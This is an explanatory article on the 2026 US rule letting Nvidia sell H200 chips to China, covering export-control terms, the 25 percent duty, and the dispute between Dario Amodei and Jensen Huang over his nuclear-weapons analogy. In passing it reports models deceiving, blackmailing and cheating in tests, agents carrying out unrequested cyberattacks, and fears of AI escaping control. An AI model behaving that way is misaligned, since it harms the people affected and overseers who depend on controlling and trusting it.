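# Selling US AI chips to China: Dario Amodei's North Korea comparison and Jensen Huang's case for exports

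## The decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China

In January 2026 the US government opened a legal route for Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market for AI chips, to sell its powerful H200 chip to customers in China. For more than three years, US export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods to certain countries without a government licence, had kept chips of that class off the legal Chinese market. Two American chief executives became the best-known voices in the dispute. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, wants the US to withhold such chips, and at Davos that month he likened the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, who co-founded and runs Nvidia, wants to sell them so that AI developers everywhere, including Chinese ones, keep building on American technology.

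### What the chips do

An AI chip (also called a GPU or an accelerator) is a processor that does many calculations at once. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and making or using one consists mostly of multiplication, which thousands of small circuits can share. Training builds a model from data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or write a program. Compute is the total computing power available for both, and companies get more of it by wiring thousands of chips into a cluster.

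Developers have relied on more and more compute to improve the leading models. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that opposes the H200 sales, Chris McGuire writes that the compute used in a leading training run has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. In inference, compute limits how many people a company can serve and how long a model can work on each request.

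A chip's usefulness for this work depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP) and its memory bandwidth. TPP, the measure US regulators use, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,840 (990 × 16). Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can move to and from its memory each second, and it depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor. Training needs plenty of both. Inference often leaves the processor waiting for data, which is why SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* calls bandwidth arguably the most important improvement in Nvidia's newer chips.

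| Nvidia chip | Generation | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, cut down for China | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | Under licence since August 2025 |
| H200 | Hopper | 15,840 | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case review |
| B30A | Blackwell, proposed for China | about 30,000 | 4.0 TB/s | Presumption of denial |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 60,000 | 8.0 TB/s | Presumption of denial |

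The TPP figures for the two Hopper chips come from *Trump Okays Nvidia H200 Sales To China*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. The rest come from *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a briefing by the bank MUFG. Its B30A numbers are estimates, since Nvidia never put that chip on sale.

The H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20 but only a fifth more memory bandwidth. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under limits on processing, so it reduced the chip's processing power but kept its memory bandwidth high. A Chinese company that already owned H20s could therefore run models fairly well on them, but it lacked a good chip for training, such as the H200.

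The H200's gap with Blackwell, the generation US companies were installing when the rule came out, is harder to measure. The B300's TPP of 60,000 is based on calculations with 4-bit numbers, a coarse format that Hopper chips don't support. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an Institute for Progress think-tank report that also argues against the sales, notes that developers were still training mostly with 8-bit or longer numbers, and that the B300 does a third as many 8-bit operations as 4-bit ones. Its TPP for 8-bit work is therefore roughly 40,000, or two and a half times the H200's. The H200 is also cheaper. The institute estimates that it delivers about 70 percent of the B300's training performance per dollar, so a Chinese lab could match an American training cluster by spending about 50 percent more. For inference, the institute found near parity on many tasks and a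 Blackwell advantage of up to five times on the tasks that suit it best. Nvidia's marketing had claimed an advantage of thirty times by comparing Blackwell's best case with Hopper's worst.

Calling the H200 "previous generation" is accurate but can be misleading. In December 2025, by the institute's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. The institute expected the chips to stay useful for training leading models through 2026, but was less sure about later years because Nvidia had begun to release a new generation about once a year.

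### From the 2022 controls to the December announcement

The controls date from October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces them, barred exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the package the most expansive export control action in decades. It covered chips with potential military uses, supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the month before that the US used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now wanted as large a lead as possible. The H200 decision partly returns to the earlier approach.

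The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia responded by designing chips that the rules still allowed, and how BIS then tightened the rules. After October 2022 Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links between chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600). DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, used H800s for its language model. In October 2023 BIS changed its thresholds to focus on processing performance and performance density, which restricted both chips, and Nvidia then introduced the H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM as well.

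The second Trump administration tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales to China. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it licensed the H20 in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials objected that Washington was bargaining away national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, which it had previously refused to do when China asked. Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 almost as soon as it became available again.

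In the autumn Trump declined to let Nvidia sell the B30A, in effect half a B300. On December 8, 2025, he announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the US would receive 25 percent. In the post, which DW quoted, he wrote that President Xi had "responded positively". The Bloomberg report *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) described weeks of deliberation with advisers before the decision. Trump promised the same approach for AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers.

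### The terms of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into regulation with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial and in practice refused them. It now reviews them case by case, and can still refuse any licence. In a BIS press release, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", a reason close to Huang's.

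The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The B300 exceeds both limits. The B30A would meet the bandwidth limit but exceed the processing limit.

An exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, and that they will not divert chip-factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This promise could be hard to keep if it is read strictly. The Institute for Progress points out that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on the same 4-nanometre process, and that the two generations also compete for memory and packaging. How much the condition restricts sales depends on how full TSMC's production lines are and how closely BIS checks.

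The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50 percent of what the maker has shipped to US customers for domestic use, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. (The preamble counts shipments and the regulation counts TPP, but for a single model the limit is the same.) The Effective Altruism Forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States. If that is right, China could get about 1 million. In December, before the cap was known, McGuire modelled 3 million H200s going to China in 2026 alone, so his projections overstate what the rule would allow. Because American buyers are moving to Blackwell, the cap would presumably rise only slowly.

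An independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before any shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must also confirm that no party to the deal is on the Entity List, the US register of restricted foreign organisations, which includes Huawei. None of these users or organisations may get remote access to the chips either. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers in China and seven other places, including North Korea and Russia. The cloud company may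 not pass on models trained on the chips to customers not named in the licence unless BIS agrees.

Much of this depends on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia and what Nvidia tells BIS. BIS promises routine checks, but the Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that BIS had struggled to inspect licensed users in China. It also noted that Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between civilian and military organisations. The conditions on quantity and performance are much easier to verify than those on use.

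The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces the presumption of denial, though it could apply under the new policy for chips to use in Shanghai. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* that BIS did not explain the difference. The restriction makes it harder for Chinese cloud companies to compete with American ones abroad.

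### How the government collects its 25 percent

The fee comes from a proclamation that Trump signed on January 14, not from the BIS rule. Published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), it puts a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer and industrial products and the public sector, which leaves very little to tax except chips bound for China. Those chips have to enter the US because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and the BIS rule requires testing on American soil. Importers who re-export goods can usually claim a refund of ordinary customs duties, but the proclamation rules out refunds of this duty.

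The detour through the US has a legal purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Calling the payment an import duty might satisfy both. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found both questions unsettled. It also doubted that the trade law behind the duty, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, covers chips that enter only for a test the government requires. Trump weakened the argument that the payment is an import duty when he said, as quoted by Lawfare, that the US "is getting 25 percent of the chips" by value. But a court may never rule on it, because Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff and might lose the licences if it won.

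### What the two companies stand to gain

Huang and Amodei had been quarrelling for most of a year by then. In January 2025 Amodei published an essay arguing that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important. That spring Anthropic called for stricter controls and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these stories as tall tales. At a technology fair in Paris in June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI and accused him of thinking it so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. On a podcast the next month, Amodei called that an outrageous lie.

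Much of this was about motive, and both companies do have money at stake. By McGuire's account, China brought in 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, and in 2025 Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) estimated demand without supply constraints at $40–50 billion and suggested that Nvidia might raise prices enough to cover the US government's 25 percent cut. The volume cap would hold sales below that. At MUFG's price of roughly $30,000 per H200, a million chips would bring in about $30 billion in all. Nvidia also has a longer-term stake in CUDA, its programming platform, for which developers have written much of the world's AI software. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) reports that the company lobbied against the controls and warned that they were creating new rivals.

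Anthropic's interests are more mixed. It competes with Chinese model makers such as DeepSeek, and a shortage of chips in China weakens them. It also buys a lot of compute, and could gain if TSMC's capacity went to chips for American customers. But some of that compute runs on Nvidia chips, alongside Google's and Amazon's. In November 2025 Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, as part of a deal in which Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft on Nvidia hardware. Two months later Amodei was attacking the business of a supplier and prospective shareholder, though he had less risky ways to serve his company's interests.

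Huang's and Amodei's commercial interests don't show which of them is right. Huang would profit from the sales whether or not they kept Chinese developers on American technology, and Amodei would benefit from weaker Chinese rivals even if the delay made no one safer.

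## Amodei's argument that withholding chips gains time

Amodei argued against the sales twice in Davos on January 20, 2026, five days after the new rule took effect. He told John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, that it would be "a big mistake" to ship the chips, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He explained why on a World Economic Forum panel called "The Day After AGI", which he shared with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.) Amodei gave a fuller version of the argument on January 26 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more worth reading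 than its warnings. One of those remedies is withholding chips from China, which Amodei calls perhaps the most important single action.

### The steps of the argument

Together, the panel and the essay give an argument in six steps.

1. AI that outdoes people at almost everything may be one to two years away. Models already write much of Anthropic's code, and Amodei expects them to take over more of the research too, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. He allowed that chip production and training runs won't speed up in the same way, and that it could take a few years.
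2. The companies building this AI need time to make it safe. Amodei compares training a model to growing something, and developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests.
3. They can't take that time while a rival builds the same thing. When the panel's moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were working at a similar pace.
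4. An agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce, and AI is too valuable for a government to give up on trust.
5. China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and the critical period for AI will very likely fall within those years.
6. Refusing to sell China chips, or the machines that make them, therefore holds it back when it matters most. Democracies gain a buffer that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

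Amodei told the panel that holding China back would leave "competition between me and Demis", and that he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

Amodei thinks Chinese labs have excellent engineers but too few chips, and that they have stayed close to American labs partly by using American hardware. This would explain why steps 3 and 5 seem to conflict, with China both keeping pace with American labs and being years behind. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic attributed China's closeness to smuggling and access to computing in foreign data centres, among other things. Legal sales would give Chinese labs more American hardware.

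### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Minton Beddoes also asked about the administration's argument that selling chips would bind China into American supply chains. Amodei replied that this might make sense for telecoms equipment but not for a technology as significant as AI, and he brought up North Korea and Boeing in the same answer.

In the essay, Amodei calls the AI he describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything on a computer that a remote employee can, and works alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people with these abilities appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser would tell the head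 of state.

Amodei thinks that if one country's military controlled the geniuses and no other country had an equivalent, the others could not defend themselves. He compares this to a war between humans and mice. The geniuses could design better drones and speed up their manufacture, break into almost any computer system, target individuals with propaganda and advise on strategy. They could also design the next generation of AI, so the leading country might extend its lead. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party gaining this power first, since China is second only to the US in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He lists democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, as lesser dangers.

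In this picture, a country needs chips both to train the model and to run the copies, so a country with the same model and a tenth of the chips would have roughly a tenth as many geniuses.

### From keeping a lead to spending it

A year earlier, Amodei had defended the controls for a somewhat different reason in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just come close to the best American models at a lower cost, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. On January 29, 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei answered this line of thought by arguing that efficiency doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because companies put the savings into training better models.

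Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might take the lead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China didn't have them, the world would be "unipolar" for at least a while, and the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips did not worry him much, because the controls were meant to keep China from getting millions, and that many would be hard to smuggle. The H200 rule could let in around a million chips legally, which is a big change by that standard.

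So in 2025 Amodei mostly wanted the lead for the power it would bring, and in 2026 he also wanted to use it to develop AI more slowly. Slowing down shortens the lead. If the US is two years ahead and wants to remain one year ahead, it can give up only one year for safety. In the January essay, Amodei calls for a more careful pace that is still fast enough to "comfortably beat" the autocracies, but he doesn't say how to divide the time.

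In January 2026 Amodei called substantially slowing AI untenable and hoped for a "slight moderation". By September slowing down had become his main point, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

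In September, Amodei also expanded his proposals on China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against chip smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres from China. He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. The measures against smuggling and remote use were new to his list, but his January essay had already called for an end to equipment sales. A month before that essay, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, had called chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor the US could control.

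### How much time a shortage of chips could buy

On the panel, Hassabis gave a longer forecast than Amodei's, five to ten years. He said that AI can quickly check its answers in coding and mathematics, but that a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment, and that models still lacked the creativity to come up with new theories. He favoured international cooperation on minimum safety standards, and perhaps a slightly slower pace, which would take some coordination. Amodei said he wished Hassabis's timeline were right.

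A long timeline would weaken Amodei's argument, though. In a footnote to the January essay, he concedes that withholding chips can gain a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own. If powerful AI were ten years off, those years could run out before it arrived. In another footnote, he says he would refuse to sell even then, since China is determined to build a chip industry anyway and American chips would only help its AI in the meantime. That may be a good reason to refuse, but it concerns China's relative strength rather than gaining time at the critical moment. The speed-up that Amodei described in September is evidence for his shorter forecast.

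Even a few years would take a very large shortage. In the DeepSeek essay Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year, and he expected labs in both countries to adopt each other's savings. On those assumptions, a lab with 1/*k* of its rival's budget needs log *k* / log 4 years to train what the rival can train today:

| Rival's advantage in computing | Delay for the weaker lab |
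|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 year |
| 10 times | 1.7 years |
| 25 times | 2.3 years |
| 64 times | 3 years |

According to the analysis that Anthropic cited in May, Huawei's total computing capacity for 2026 is 4 percent of Nvidia's. If China had no other computing capacity, it would be on the 25-times row. Imports that raised its share to 25 percent would cut the delay to one year. This estimate is crude, because growth in the weaker lab's budget would shorten the delay and any advances American labs kept secret would lengthen it. But it fits Amodei's ceiling of a few years and may explain why he cares so much about loopholes.

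It is less clear that anyone would use the time for safety. The US has several leading AI companies besides Anthropic and Google, and they compete hard. In January Amodei was confident that a common legal framework could handle this competition. By September he wrote that some useful kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need the government's support. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump rejected the idea within days, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

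Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. So Minton Beddoes had a point, at least for a delay of weeks. Amodei's position on longer delays hasn't changed much. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Withholding chips would make it safer for American companies to slow down, but wouldn't force them to.

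### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

Many critics think pursuing a lead makes everyone less careful. If Washington treats AI as a contest it has to win, Beijing has a reason to spend more and test less, and American companies can point to China whenever someone asks them to wait.

An overwhelming American lead could also raise the risk of war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that such a lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. Amodei has given them some grounds for alarm by writing publicly that a temporary lead might become permanent.

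Some people inside Chinese labs feel caught in a race. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year. Liu wrote that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, so he had "no choice" but to join in. He particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reason for continuing is very close to Amodei's, although this is one man's blog post and he was writing about competition between companies more than about export controls.

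Amodei answers in the January essay that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. He admits that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. His argument is a fairly good response to the hope that China would relax if America did, but a weaker one to the danger of a desperate move by China, which grows with the size of the lead he wants. For the H200 alone, that danger is probably small, because refusing to sell it would only have continued a restriction that China had already lived with for three years. Blocking access to equipment and foreign data centres as well would provoke China more.

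### Whether a lead in models brings military dominance

Bauschard also asks what a country would be leading in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better factories or stronger cyber defences, and a lead on a benchmark can vanish with the next release. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units. He argues that what matters is a specific capability the other side can't counter, used on a large scale for long enough to make a difference.

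In January, Amodei had answered two related objections. The first was that nuclear weapons would deter an attacker however good its AI was. He replied that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or blind the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which to respond with nuclear weapons. He granted that all of this may prove infeasible, but said the stakes were too high to rely on that. The second objection was that defences would improve along with attacks. He answered that only a comparably powerful AI could supply such defences, so they would still depend on who has one.

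Both replies assume AI as capable as Amodei's full "country of geniuses". They don't show that a lead of a few months with today's kind of model would be worth much on a battlefield, and Bauschard is right to ask for the missing steps in the argument. But if factories matter as much as he thinks, an American lead in AI would be less decisive and a Chinese lead would be more dangerous. In 2025 Amodei had already named China's large industrial base as a reason why equality in AI would not be safe for the US.

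Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming it will obey the Chinese government. Amodei addresses both cases in the September passage that Bauschard quotes, saying that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily.

### Beijing's charge of Cold War thinking

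China responded to the September essay within two days. The Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering" (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Some Americans made the same complaint. Shultz notes that Amodei denies wanting an AI cold war but cheerfully described his position on China as hawkish (*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, 2026).

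Amodei had tried to preempt this charge in earlier essays. He wrote in January that he had no animosity toward China and that the Chinese people were the most likely victims of their government's AI. In 2025 he wrote that everyone should share in the scientific and medical benefits, and that the aim was only to prevent military dominance. But an export ban limits both medical and military uses, because the same chips can help design drugs and drones.

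The Chinese analyst Xiang Ligang raised a harder objection in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He called it contradictory to say that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The two aims are compatible in principle, and the last step of Amodei's September plan is for democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. But a freeze agreed while the US was ahead would keep China in second place, so China would presumably want something in exchange. Access to American chips is an obvious candidate, and the US would have less to offer if it had already sold them.

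## The comparison with nuclear weapons for North Korea, and the replies

Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea at least three times within a week: in the Bloomberg interview, on the Davos panel and in his January essay. Many news reports shortened the remark and left out the argument he was answering. Huang heard a fuller version, but his best-known replies are also about the nuclear weapons, not the part about Boeing.

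### Three wordings

In the interview, Amodei called the sales "crazy". Bloomberg quoted him as saying they were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and ended the quotation there. PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'* also included an "I don't know" before the comparison and the word "bragging" after it. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) added the rest, that Boeing had made the casings. Amodei also talked about his "country of geniuses", and a listener could easily take the nuclear weapons as a measure of how dangerous it would be.

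On the panel, Amodei was answering Minton Beddoes's question about binding China into American supply chains. He began a concession about telecoms with "If this was telecom or something" but did not finish the sentence. He described the policy as getting "random countries" to fill their data centres with Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's, although Minton Beddoes had asked about China itself. He then asked whether the US would sell nuclear weapons to North Korea because the sale "produces some profit for Boeing", and tell itself it was winning because "these cases were made by Boeing" (the wording in the World Economic Forum's automatic transcript). He added that the analogy should make clear how he saw the trade-off.

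Amodei was clearest in the essay, where he mocked the idea that "spreading our tech stack around the world" lets America win a "general, unspecified economic battle". In this version of the comparison, he no longer mentions Boeing's profit, and the boast is that the US is "winning".

On the panel and in the essay, Amodei was attacking a particular argument for the sales, but many readers never learned that. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported the same day that he had "compared artificial intelligence chips to nuclear weapons", without mentioning Boeing. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) also left Boeing out. TechRadar mentioned Boeing but took Amodei to be implying that Nvidia was itself a "nuclear" threat.

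### Weapon, buyer, casing, Boeing and boast

| In the comparison | In the dispute over chips | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | The AI that China could build and run with American chips | Depends on how powerful AI becomes |
| North Korea | China under the Communist Party | Both are autocracies and US adversaries, but China is far richer and has a strong AI industry |
| Missile casing | The American-made part | Poor, because a casing is only a shell and the chip does the computing |
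| Boeing | Nvidia | Good, since both are American suppliers that would profit |
| Boast of "winning" | The claim that America wins if others build on its technology | Fair only if the benefit is mostly prestige |

The casing is the hardest part of the comparison to interpret. If the chip is the weapon, the casing is little more than an American label on it. If the weapon is the finished Chinese AI, the chip is the casing. On this second reading, Amodei understates the chip's importance, because a warhead would work in another company's casing, while a model needs a chip to run at all. He also exaggerates how close the US is to selling a finished weapon, since China would still have to supply the engineers, the data, the electricity and the decision to use the AI against someone.

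Amodei compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The casings would give Boeing no leverage over North Korea after delivery. People who want China to depend on American supply chains think chip sales would give the US such leverage, and Huang thinks they would also keep Chinese developers working on American technology. If either is right, the US would gain more than something to boast about.

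### What the point about Boeing needs

Amodei's sentence combines two claims. The first is that when a sale gives an adversary a dangerous capability, it is no comfort that an American company made part of it. The second is that AI chips are as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He seems to believe something close to both, but the first claim, his point about Boeing, can be true even if chips are much less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

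The fact that a product is American can be a reason to sell it, but it can't make up for a large enough harm. Suppose the US sold a rival its best fighter jets and boasted that the engines were American. The boast would be foolish, even though a fighter is far less dangerous than a nuclear bomb. If the US sold the rival telephone exchanges instead, the same boast would be a sensible commercial argument, which is roughly what Amodei allowed on the panel.

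A rough formula sets out what "large enough" means. Let *H* be the harm China could do if every imported chip added to its total compute. Let *d* be displacement, the share of imported chips that replaces Chinese chips instead of adding to that total. Let *B* be the benefit to the United States, including Nvidia's profits and any lasting influence. Then the sale is a mistake if

(1 − *d*) × *H* > *B*

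With nuclear weapons for North Korea, *H* is enormous and *B* is trivial, so nobody has to estimate anything. With chips, all three quantities are in dispute. If nine out of ten imported chips merely replaced Huawei's, the harm would have to be more than ten times the benefit for the sale to be a mistake. The harm must be large, though not necessarily nuclear in scale, and China must be unable to get much of the same capability elsewhere. The comparison assumes both conditions without defending them, but Amodei gives reasons for believing them in his essay.

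### "Lunacy" and "a lousy analogy"

In April 2026, Huang answered the comparison in a long argument with Dwarkesh Patel on Patel's podcast, in the episode *Jensen Huang*. Huang was then Nvidia's chief executive; the company announced his resignation on November 12. Patel said he hadn't made up his mind about the sales but liked to argue against his guests, and that he had put the opposite case to Amodei.

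Patel's main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced days earlier but withheld from the public because it was so good at finding ways to break into software. By Anthropic's account, it had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system whose developers put security first. Patel asked whether China would threaten American security if it had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

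Before North Korea came up, Patel asked Huang how it would be good if a Chinese lab built the next Mythos first and found the holes in American software, all on Nvidia hardware. "It's not good," Huang said, and added that the US shouldn't let it happen. This concedes most of Amodei's point about Boeing, because Huang accepts that the use of American chips would not make up for that outcome. But he disputes that withholding chips would prevent it, and he thinks the US would lose the world's second-largest computing market by trying.

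Patel then quoted Amodei's comparison, and Huang said that comparing AI to anything in it was "lunacy". Patel next compared AI to enriched uranium, which he said also has good and bad uses, but which the US still doesn't want to send to other countries. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and "an illogical analogy". NDTV's *'Lunacy'* later printed these answers as a single quotation directed at Amodei, but Huang had used "lousy" and "illogical" to describe Patel's uranium analogy.

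Patel pressed him again, asking how compute is not a weapon if it can run a model that breaks into American software. Huang answered that researchers and governments should talk to China and agree not to use AI that way, and that the US should make sure it has the most and the best chips. Patel later granted that compute "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind". Huang replied that the same could be said of microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. When Patel returned to uranium, Huang said of Nvidia's product that "it's a chip that they can make themselves".

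### A billion people with Nvidia chips

In May, Huang gave a more polished answer to a computing class at Stanford. *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, in Tom's Hardware, reports him saying that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs, and that he recommends GPUs to his children and the people he loves but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. He called the analogy "stupid" and said that if you start from it, "you can't finish the rest of the thoughts".

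This answers the claim that a GPU is itself a weapon, but most of those billion people have a graphics card in a home computer, while AI companies install H200s by the thousand. (A month earlier, Huang had told Patel that there were several hundred million Nvidia GPUs in the world.) A parent's willingness to give a child a gaming card has no bearing on whether to sell a cluster to companies favoured by a foreign government.

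A reader posting as trica commented on the website that a single GPU is more like 0.001 percent of an atomic bomb factory. At that rate, 100,000 chips would equal one factory, and the million or so H200s that the January rule might allow into China would equal ten. The comparison includes the number of chips, which Huang doesn't address in his answer, though the figure isn't a serious estimate.

The Stanford answer also doesn't address the point about Boeing. Selling China a million H200s could still be a bad deal even if GPUs are nothing like bombs.

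### Chips have mostly civilian uses

Jowi Morales, who wrote the Tom's Hardware article, agrees with Huang that AI GPUs differ from missiles, because missiles have one military purpose while scientists and businesses use GPUs for all sorts of work. But he also calls AI a dual-use technology and notes that armed forces could use the same chips and models for intelligence analysis, simulations and autonomous systems. He thinks both sides have valid points and expects it will take years, if not decades, to learn which policy works better.

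Patel's comparison with uranium answers this objection better than Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons, because governments restrict uranium even though power stations run on it. But it supports a weaker conclusion than Patel wanted, since it is as much an argument for selling with safeguards as for refusing to sell. Countries do sell each other enriched uranium, and international inspectors check what happens to it. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 5 percent, while a bomb needs around 90 percent. Another Tom's Hardware reader, Notton, objected that these different grades made programmes such as Atoms for Peace possible. Under that programme, which began in the 1950s, the US shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

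Good safeguards are harder to design for chips than for nuclear material. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but the same H200 can run a drug-design model one day and a hacking model the next, and it looks the same either way. The closest equivalent to an enrichment limit is a performance limit like the one BIS set, which restricts hospitals as much as armies.

Old supercomputers may be a closer precedent than uranium. A reader posting as ejolson recalled that the US once controlled exports of Cray's machines because a buyer could use them to design nuclear weapons. Like AI chips, those machines were general-purpose. The same reader thought comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons was fearmongering, so a person can reject the comparison and still see a reason for controls.

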